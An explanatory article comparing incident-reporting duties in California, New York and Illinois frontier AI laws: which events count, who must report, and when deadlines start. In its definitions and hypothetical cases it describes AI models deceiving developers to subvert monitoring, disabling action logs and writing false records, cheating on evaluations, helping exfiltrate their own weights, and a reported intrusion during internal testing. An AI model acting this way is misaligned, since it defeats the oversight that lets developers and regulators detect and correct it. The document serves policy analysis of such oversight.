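# Incident-Reporting Deadlines and Scope in Frontier AI Bills

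## What is an incident-reporting duty, and which frontier AI bills contain one?

An incident-reporting duty legally requires a company that learns of a serious event to tell a named public authority within a fixed time. Data-breach laws work this way. Since 2024, legislators in several US states have tried to impose a similar duty on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Three later bills are now law: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315.

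In Illinois, for example, section 15 of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The first report can be brief, and the developer may amend it as it learns more. The rule defines who must report, which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, and who receives the report. Changing any of the others can matter as much as changing the number of hours.

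### What the authority can do with a report

All three enacted laws set a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so that authorities can act while the danger is still unfolding. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital's network, for example, the police or a public safety agency can step in only if they know about it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, states in its legislative findings that reports must be timely because authorities need prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The urgent notice goes to an authority suited to the danger, which may be different from the office that collects ordinary reports. In New York, the developer must also file the ordinary report, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in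 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A second, slower use of the reports is to help the office that receives them notice when the same failure has occurred at two developers, which each see only their own failures. The New York and Illinois laws both direct the receiving agency to publish an annual report to legislators and the governor, with the incidents anonymized and aggregated. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. A few days' delay in the original filing makes little difference for this use. An incident that a developer reports in Illinois in January 2027 could take almost two years to appear in the annual report, although officials may forward the individual report to the legislature or the governor sooner.

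The same annual reports must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends, so incident reports can serve as evidence for later rules. New York also let its new office write regulations, including requirements for more information after an incident. But this evidence depends on developers filing reports. If they file none for two years, officials cannot easily tell whether nothing went wrong or whether the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the problems that occurred.

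The agencies in both states must review developers' reports and may review reports from members of the public, but neither law requires a particular response to an incident after the review.

### Which models and which companies

The laws apply to "frontier" AI, which they define by the amount of calculation used in training. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that largely make up a modern AI model. The New York and Illinois laws define a "foundation model" as one that learned from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model becomes a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material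 modification by the developer.

SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

Computing power is a rough stand-in for what a model can do. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But a model that reaches the same ability with less computation falls outside the law. Illinois legislators addressed this only by encouraging frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models, without requiring it.

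A *frontier developer* is a company (or any other nongovernmental person or group) that trains a frontier model or starts to train one. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large ones.

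Earlier drafts used training costs instead of developer revenue to help set their scope. SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of those models. The RAISE Act began with similar tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The 2026 rewrite dropped the computing-cost tests and used revenue to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes this change as narrowing the group with additional obligations.

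### How the four bills came about

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Reporting was a small part of the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo an annual outside audit, and take reasonable care to avoid building models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

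New York's RAISE Act passed the state Senate on June 12, 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It too would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and it would also have barred them from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

While the RAISE Act awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, California tried again with a lighter bill. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires developers to report incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. She signed the bill that did so, S8828, on March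 27, 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 had been before the state Senate since January 2025. According to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, senators adopted four floor amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5 on the same day, May 21, 2026. The House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The three enacted laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the result a de facto national standard, on the reasoning that the leading developers will operate in all three states anyway. That seems right for the definitions but less so for incident reporting, where a developer may owe notices about a single event to different offices on different days. All three states provide a way to avoid this duplication. If a state designates a federal reporting rule at least substantially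 equivalent to its own, a developer can comply by following the federal rule, though in New York it must still send the state copies of its reports.

### The chapter amendment

New York's law has two signatures because developers will have to follow an amended version of the text that the legislature passed in June 2025. The governor can sign a bill, veto it or approve it with changes. Those changes are made through a *chapter amendment*, which Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) describes as a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on the first.

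The process usually runs from summer to the following spring. Both chambers pass a bill, typically in June, and the governor spends the next several months negotiating with legislative leaders, their staff and the bill's sponsors. The governor then signs the original bill and issues a memo listing the agreed changes, and the sponsors commit both houses to vote on those changes in the next session. Nothing formally obliges the legislature to follow through. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* adds that no legislature has yet failed to do so, and that Hochul has used this process on about one bill in seven, more than any previous governor.

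The talks happen in private and let a small group rework what 213 legislators voted for. John Kaehny, who runs the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, complained in New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) that the practice makes the state capital less accountable, and said that some of Hochul's amendments had undermined the basic intent of the bills.

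In her signing memo for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, S8828, then repealed and replaced the whole article of law that the original bill had created. It kept the 72-hour deadline but changed the recipient of reports from the Attorney General to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. It also moved the start date from 90 days after the bill became law to January 1, 2027.

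Readers of commentary on the RAISE Act therefore need to check which version it describes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, appeared after the rewrite but still attributed to New York a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. S8828 has no computing-cost test, and its threshold is more than 50 people.

### When Illinois's duty begins

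Lawyers' summaries of SB 315 leave some doubt about when incident reporting starts. Davis Wright Tremaine introduces a list of core requirements that includes incident reporting with the words "beginning January 1, 2028", so a reader could easily apply that date to the whole list. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts "many substantive compliance obligations" in 2028. Wilson Sonsini says most of the law starts in 2027, and only the safety framework and the audits start a year later.

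The statute supports the last reading. Section 99, in the version that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote, makes the whole act effective on January 1, 2027, and the House passed that version unamended. Only the duties to publish a safety framework, in section 10(a), and to hire an independent auditor, in section 10(d), have later start dates, both in 2028. Section 15(c), which contains the reporting duty, has no date of its own, so Illinois developers must report incidents from January 1, 2027, the same day as developers in New York.

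As of early December 2026, then, California's is the only one of these duties in force.

| Bill | Status | Deadline | Recipient of the ordinary report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | 72 hours | Attorney General | None |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES | January 1, 2026 |
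| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; law since December 2025; final text (S8828) March 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |

The deadlines are the easiest column to compare, but they can mislead because they apply only to events within a law's scope, meaning the range of events it counts as incidents. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has been harmed yet. Under SB 1047, the theft would have been reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the New York and Illinois laws, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither state's reporting period would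 begin on the day of the theft, whether the limit was 72 hours or 15 days.

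## Which events must be reported?

A theft of weights can be reportable under SB 1047 but not under the later laws because legislators changed the test for reporting. SB 1047 covered events that made a disaster more likely. With one exception, the enacted laws cover only events in which a model has already hurt someone or caused damage on an enormous scale.

### Events that raise the risk

Section 22602 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by any of four routes:

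- A model autonomously does something that no user asked for.
- Someone steals, misappropriates, maliciously uses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights "escape".
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including the controls that limit who can modify the model.
- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause a critical harm or materially enable one.

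The bill defines critical harm to include mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. A third category is harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A final clause adds other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill does not define "mass casualties".

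An event can be reportable before any of these harms happens, and the increase in risk can be small as long as it is demonstrable. That requirement matters a great deal because the routes are so broad. For example, an AI agent that tidies a folder nobody mentioned has done something no user asked for, but a developer could safely leave this unreported because nobody could show that it makes a catastrophe more likely. Many other events are more serious than this without being obvious emergencies, and the definition gives no method for deciding which of them raise the risk.

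The RAISE Act began with the same four routes and a slightly different test. The New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the version that passed in June 2025, defines a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an event of one of the four kinds that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The difference between increasing a risk and providing evidence of one matters for near misses. If a developer catches a model lying about what it has been doing, the lie may not make a catastrophe any more likely, because the model already had the tendency and the developer has only just found out. On a strict reading of SB 1047, the developer would have nothing to report because the risk has not increased, but under New York's wording the discovery itself could be reportable.

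New York's bill also lists known cases of critical harm separately, because it is not obvious that a completed disaster "increases the risk" of a disaster. The sponsors added this provision late, and it does not appear in an earlier print, 6953-A, which the New York State Senate published. New York's fourth route was wider too, covering any unauthorized use of a frontier model that gave the required evidence, whatever the user's intent.

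In other respects, the June 2025 text was narrower than SB 1047. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" (the earlier print had said "limited"). The text had no separate category for attacks on infrastructure. If a human hacker closely directed the model, even a highly destructive cyberattack would not have counted as critical harm.

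### The enacted definition

California replaced all of this with a list of four kinds of event, which the other two states then adopted. The definition is in section 22757.11(d) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in section 1420 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and in section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's text, with no difference of substance. A critical safety incident is any of these:

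1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

For incidents involving model weights, one injured person is enough, and the injury does not have to be serious. Property damage does not count, however large. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second definition of "critical safety incident" that includes property damage and covers foundation models of any size. That definition is used only to identify the employees the chapter protects, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It does not add to what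 a developer must report. The act does not explain why the reporting duty uses the narrower definition.

A developer may also find it hard to link an injury to the theft of its model. A thief could use the copied model months later in another country, and the developer might never find out.

**Catastrophic harm.** This category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control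 of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow this further. They cover risk from information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could qualify, but a fall in a company's share price does not. None of the three laws specifies how to treat lost revenue or the expense of rebuilding a network, which can account for much of the cost of a cyberattack.

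It is also slightly unclear whether the actual harm must pass the threshold. The natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 deaths "materializes" only when more than 50 people die. One could argue instead that the same risk partly materializes when an attack that could have killed hundreds kills three. The first reading fits the wording better, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) adopt it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

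**Loss of control.** A loss of control must also be reported if it injures even one person, but not if it only damages property. The laws do not define "loss of control" or specify whose control must be lost. A model that ignores its user's instructions and injures someone seems to qualify. The case is much harder when the model does what a malicious user wants, because only the developer has lost control.

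This leaves a gap for ordinary misuse. Suppose someone uses a frontier model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and kills 30 people. The weights are secure, and the model followed its user's instructions and did not deceive the developer. Thirty deaths are also too few to meet the natural reading of catastrophic risk. The developer might well tell the police, but probably none of the three laws would require a report.

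**Deception.** The last category is the only one that can cover a near miss. Nobody has to be hurt, but all of the following must be true of the frontier model's behavior at once:

- The model uses deceptive techniques.
- It uses them against its own developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

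Each condition excludes some worrying events. A model may deceive a customer or the cloud company hosting it without deceiving its developer, or openly switch off a safeguard without deceiving anyone. The laws do not define deception, and the phrase "to subvert" suggests a purpose, which is difficult to establish for a machine. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a model gets around a restriction, one observer may see deceit and another a system using every available means to finish its task.

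The exception for evaluations applies only if the test was designed to bring out this particular behavior. If a company is testing a model's skill at chemistry and the model tampers with the test's records, the exception probably does not apply.

The final condition is the hardest to meet. Like SB 1047, it requires a demonstrable increase in risk, but the increase must also be material and must concern catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A developer may need weeks of investigation to decide whether a deceptive act meets this condition. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring this before a report, since one reason to have reports is to find out how serious an event was.

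The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that already fits the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, an ongoing attack on a hospital's network that has not yet hurt anyone would not qualify merely because someone may soon die.

### Four invented cases

Four hypothetical events illustrate the differences. In the first, an intruder copies the weights of a company's most capable model, but nobody has used the copy yet. In the second, a model that employees are using to write software turns off the program that records its actions. In the third, a faulty update disables the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Engineers restore the filter two days later and find no such requests in the logs. In the fourth, a criminal tells a model to attack a power company, and the model carries out the cyberattack with no further direction. The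 attack destroys $600 million of property but injures nobody.

All four models are large enough to fall within the laws.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, no injury | Probably yes, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | No |
| Model disables its monitoring in ordinary use | Uncertain; yes if this demonstrably raises the risk | Uncertain; only if it deceived the developer and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |
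| Failed safeguard caught before harm | Uncertain; probably yes if the failure was "critical" | No |
| Cyberattack costing $600 million | Yes, on the most sensible reading | Probably no |

Whether the theft of the weights must be reported under SB 1047 depends on the model. A thief who holds the weights can try to remove the safeguards and can run the model where its developer cannot monitor it, so the theft of a model that is good at designing weapons would clearly raise the risk of harm. This would be harder to show for a model no more capable than others that anyone can already download. Under the enacted laws, the theft becomes reportable only if an injury follows. The event could also qualify as deception if, unlike in an ordinary burglary, the model helped smuggle out its own weights by misleading its developer.

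The disabled monitoring is the hardest of the four. It could be reportable under SB 1047 as autonomous behavior or as a failure of controls, but the developer would still have to decide whether the risk had increased. Under the enacted laws, much depends on what the model did next. If it stopped the recording program to speed up its work and left an obvious trace, there may have been no deception. There almost certainly was deception if it also wrote false records to make the program seem to be running. Even then, a developer could argue in good faith that a model hiding a shortcut in a software project shows nothing about the risk of mass casualties.

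The failed filter increased risk for two days, and the developer was lucky that the logs show no misuse. Under SB 1047, a developer might argue that clean logs mean risk did not increase, but that argument is weak.

The $600 million attack is above SB 1047's damage threshold but $400 million below the enacted one. A power company is critical infrastructure, and the criminal's use of the model was presumably unauthorized. The only doubt under SB 1047 is whether a harm that has already happened increases the risk of harm, a doubt New York later removed. The June 2025 RAISE Act would have covered the attack as good evidence that a billion-dollar attack had become more likely, although $600 million in damage was too little to count as a critical harm. The enacted laws have no equivalent provision for harm below their threshold, so the developer would have to report the attack only if the model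 had also deceived the developer in the way the last category describes.

### Which developers the duty binds

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but section 22757.15 allows penalties only for large frontier developers that fail to report, up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement, except that they set a higher maximum for repeat violations.

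A young company could therefore raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model, earn $50 million a year and owe reports in all three states, yet face no civil penalty under these laws for withholding them. The duty to report may still influence such a company, because its lawyers will tell it to obey the law and its investors may ask whether it complies.

The June 2025 RAISE Act had no such mismatch. It bound only large developers, which it defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. All of them faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The rewrite extended the duty to more companies and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

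Companies that only use a frontier model have no duty to report. Greenberg Traurig says this about Illinois, and the definitions in the other two states lead to the same result. If a bank's AI agent causes an incident, the model's developer must report it, provided that the developer finds out. The duty is less clear for models with publicly downloadable weights. SB 1047 covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them. The enacted laws refer to incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and it is not clear whether a model that someone else has downloaded and retrained is still the original developer's.

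Only New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models.

### Internal use and smaller models

A developer may have to report an incident even if the model involved has not been released. The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and each state must create a reporting form that records whether an incident was associated with internal use. This matters because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

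It is less certain whether incidents during training must be reported. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A frontier model, however, is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If something goes wrong halfway through the run, the company already has the reporting duty, but the duty may not yet cover the unfinished model.

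Below the threshold, reporting is voluntary. California and Illinois encourage such reports, and New York's text does not mention them. The exclusion may cover highly capable models as well as weak ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which the laws also count. A commenter there thought Anthropic's largest models probably do exceed the threshold.

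Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had a model above the threshold, but it would have to report only incidents involving such models. A model just below the threshold could contribute to dozens of deaths without triggering a mandatory report under any of the three laws.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered smaller models produced by knowledge distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The enacted version has no distillation clause in its definition. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

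### Is the narrow definition a good one?

The best argument for it is that a developer can usually tell whether someone is dead or injured. It is harder to tell whether odd behavior has raised the risk of a catastrophe, and models behave oddly often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. Under a definition like SB 1047's, a cautious company might report hundreds of such attempts, and a small state office would have to find the few important ones. A less cautious company might report none and defend each decision as a reasonable judgment about risk.

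A wide reporting duty could also lead companies to run fewer tests, since any alarming result might have to be reported to the government. Arnold and Llerena, who favor a wider definition, acknowledge a version of this problem and suggest minimum testing requirements as part of the solution.

The enacted definition is clear about bodily injury but much less clear about loss of control, deception, or what it means to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The only category designed for early warning also requires the most judgment to apply.

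The main objection to a harm-based duty is that it requires developers to report what the government already knows. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials do not need a special report to learn of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. This seems right for the largest disasters, but not for every injury. A hospital may know that a patient was injured without knowing that an AI model was responsible, and the developer's records may be the only evidence of the connection. Reports in every harm-based category also come too late to prevent the first injury.

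The definition also fits poorly with the purpose that legislators gave for the reporting duty. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Dangerous capabilities will often appear first in near misses, most of which fall outside the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI intrusion a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

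Concern about false alarms is a reasonable ground for leaving out all unrequested actions by AI agents, but a poor one for leaving out the theft of a frontier model's weights. Such thefts should be rare, a company that confirms one will know what has happened, and the authorities would have good reason to want to know before anyone used the stolen copy.

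## When does the clock start, and how long does it run?

An incident report's due date depends on the length of the deadline and on the *trigger*, the moment from which the deadline runs. Comparisons of the state laws tend to give only the length. Levi and colleagues, for example, call Illinois's 72 hours "considerably shorter" than California's 15 days. But the two states use different triggers, so the real gap can be much larger than the 12-day difference in length.

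### The four triggers

Every bill except SB 53 uses the phrase "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Section 22603(g) of SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have given a developer 72 hours from learning of an incident or of such facts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the amended RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning such facts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. Section 22757.13 of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident and does not define the word.

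A reasonable-belief trigger starts the clock once the developer has actually learned facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that an incident has happened. Nobody at the company has to draw that conclusion, so a safety team that has read damning logs cannot delay the deadline by treating the matter as unresolved. A determination trigger starts the clock only when someone with authority at the company decides that an incident has happened.

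The trigger comes later than it sounds, though, because the belief must concern a critical safety incident and not just a malfunction or a break-in. Where the definition requires an injury, the developer must also know enough about the injury. Where it requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk, the facts must support a belief about that too.

None of the reporting sections specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. An engineer may see the crucial log entry days before the lawyers hear of it, and a state attorney general would probably argue that the company learned the facts when the engineer did. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, recommends that developers set up internal channels on "day one" that bring possible incidents to the right level of management in time to report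 them.

New York's wording gives two starting points joined by "or". The better reading is that the clock starts at the earlier one, although a developer might argue that it can choose the later. A company will nearly always have facts that support a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so letting it wait for the determination would leave the reasonable-belief clause with almost no effect. SB 1047 had the same ambiguity, and Illinois avoids it by having only one starting point.

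### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses its own frontier model to run equipment in a laboratory. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a technician burns a hand on a machine that should have been off. The logs contain commands nobody recognizes, but the machine is old and a faulty valve seems the most likely cause.

At 9:00 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, an engineer finds that the model received an instruction to stop but kept the machine running. The developer now has facts that support a reasonable belief that it lost control of the model and that someone was hurt as a result. Investigators test the valve, rule it out and confirm the cause on March 10. This example assumes that the event meets the legal definition of an incident under all four bills.

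| Rule | Deadline runs from | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, New York and SB 1047: 72 hours from reasonable belief | 9:00 a.m., March 3 | 9:00 a.m., March 6 |
| SB 53: 15 days, if "discovering" means reasonable belief | March 3 | March 18 |
| SB 53: 15 days, if "discovering" means confirmation | March 10 | March 25 |

March 6 is a Saturday. Neither the New York nor the Illinois reporting section makes an exception for weekends, and a developer would be unwise to assume that a state's general rules for counting time give it until Monday.

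If New York's developers could wait for a determination, the date there would be March 13.

Suppose the valve test takes a month longer, so confirmation comes on April 10. The reasonable-belief deadline stays at March 6 because later events don't affect it. Under the later reading of SB 53, the report is not due until April 25, almost eight weeks after the injury. Shortening that period to 72 hours would only move the deadline to April 13, whereas a 15-day period starting at reasonable belief would end on March 18. Whenever confirmation comes more than 12 days after reasonable belief, 15 days from belief ends sooner than 72 hours from confirmation.

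The developer also controls how quickly it investigates. It may delay in good faith because engineers want to repair the system first, lawyers want to be certain before they tell a regulator anything, or a customer holds some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written partly to comply with SB 53, describes a typical sequence in which staff triage a potential incident, investigate it and analyze whether the law requires a report. If they decide that it does, the company gathers information and reports "within the required deadlines". The framework's incident section sets no time limit for reaching that decision, though the company's internal response plan may set one. Under Illinois's rule, the 72 hours could run out before the analysis is finished.

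Reports can still come late under a reasonable-belief trigger, because the clock starts only when the developer learns the facts, and a company with poor monitoring may learn them late or never. To prove a report was late, an official would also have to reconstruct from logs and messages what the company knew at a particular hour. A determination is easier to date because the company will usually have written it down.

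### What does "discovering" mean?

The argument for March 25 is that the California Legislature could have written a reasonable-belief trigger into SB 53, as it had in SB 1047, which it passed a year earlier, but didn't. In ordinary English, discovering a leak also means more than suspecting one.

Another part of the same section supports March 18, because it lets a developer amend its report if it "discovers information" after filing. Legislators evidently expected developers to file before they knew everything, so discovery cannot require a finished investigation. An early date also better suits the purpose of the duty.

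The legislative history does not settle the question. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states in its synopsis that reports are due within 15 days "of the incident", which would mean March 16 in the example, but its detailed summary uses "discovering", as the statute does. The synopsis is probably loosely worded, since a deadline that ran from the incident could expire before the developer knew about it.

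A court might also choose a date between March 3 and March 10, reasoning that a developer can know an incident has occurred before it can fully explain the cause. The safe course is to file by March 18. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the reporting portal but does not explain what counts as discovery. Section 22757.13 authorizes Cal OES to write regulations only about equivalent federal rules, but it does not bar informal guidance.

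The uncertainty will matter less from January 2027 for a developer that must report the same event elsewhere. A developer that has written a report for Illinois by March 6 could send much the same document to California that day. But it would have no legal obligation to send it that soon, and California officials might still be the last to learn of the event.

### The imminent-danger track

Because the ordinary deadlines are too slow for life-threatening emergencies, SB 53 has a separate *imminent-danger track* with a 24-hour limit. It applies once the developer discovers that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. A risk of only minor injury does not trigger it, nor does a risk of property damage, however large.

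The 24 hours start when the danger is discovered, which may be later than when the incident is discovered. In the laboratory example, if the engineer realized at 9:00 a.m. on March 3 that the model was still running a furnace in an occupied building and could not be stopped, the disclosure would be due by 9:00 a.m. on March 4. If the engineer found out about the furnace only on March 8, the 24 hours would start then.

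The developer must disclose the incident to whichever authority suits the danger, and the law gives police and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples. A fire department can evacuate a building, and police can arrest someone who is using a model to plan a killing. Cal OES may be able to do neither, particularly if the people at risk are in Ohio. It might be the right recipient in some cases, such as an attack on several California utilities, but the developer has to decide. The provision's phrase "as required by law" is hard to interpret. It probably means that a developer must follow any other notification rules that apply, because the provision would add almost nothing if it covered only disclosures that another law already required.

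The text leaves some doubt about whether a developer that reports an imminent threat within 24 hours must also report to Cal OES within 15 days, because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one. The Assembly committee's synopsis treats the two as alternatives: the developer reports within 15 days unless the threat is imminent, "in which case" it reports to law enforcement within 24 hours. On that reading, the report to law enforcement would replace the one to Cal OES.

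This reading seems wrong. "Subject to" normally settles which of two rules prevails when they conflict, and a developer can easily comply with both of these. The committee's own detailed summary lists them as separate requirements. This reading would also have a strange result. Cal OES must publish annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and those figures would omit the most dangerous incidents if developers had reported them only to the police. A large developer also has reason to file both reports because it can be penalized for failing to report.

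New York's Section 1422 has an equivalent track in nearly identical words, including "subject to". In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Wiley Rein says that developers there still owe the ordinary report. This is one firm's opinion about another state's law, but it supports the same reading of SB 53.

Illinois also has a 24-hour rule, and its text has no "subject to" clause, so a developer there must send both the 24-hour notice and the ordinary report, which is still due within 72 hours. The two can go to different recipients. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the reporting window as shrinking to 24 hours when the risk is imminent, which could suggest that the developer sends a single report on a faster schedule.

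In New York and Illinois, the ordinary deadlines run from reasonable belief, but the 24-hour deadlines run from when the developer "discovers" the danger. If discovery means confirmation, the more urgent duty would, strangely, require more certainty. A developer with good but incomplete evidence that people are about to die would have 72 hours to tell the state and no duty yet to tell the police, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway. SB 1047's reporting provision had no separate track for emergencies, so the same 72-hour limit applied to all incidents.

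### First reports and amended reports

A developer that files early will not yet know everything about the incident, so the laws require very little in the first report. Illinois requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short and plain statement of what happened. The official forms in California and New York must request the same items, plus whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer does not have to identify the root cause or explain how it will prevent a recurrence.

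In the laboratory case, the first report could give March 1 as the date and explain that a model kept a machine running after an instruction to stop and that a technician was burned. It could add that investigators had not yet ruled out a faulty valve. The reasons for treating the event as an incident are harder to give this early than the date, but they can be provisional too. If a developer finds that a model has been deceiving it for an unknown length of time, even the date may have to be an estimate.

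All three enacted laws allow a developer to amend its report when it learns more about the incident. SB 1047's reporting provision had no such clause, but it didn't bar developers from sending corrections.

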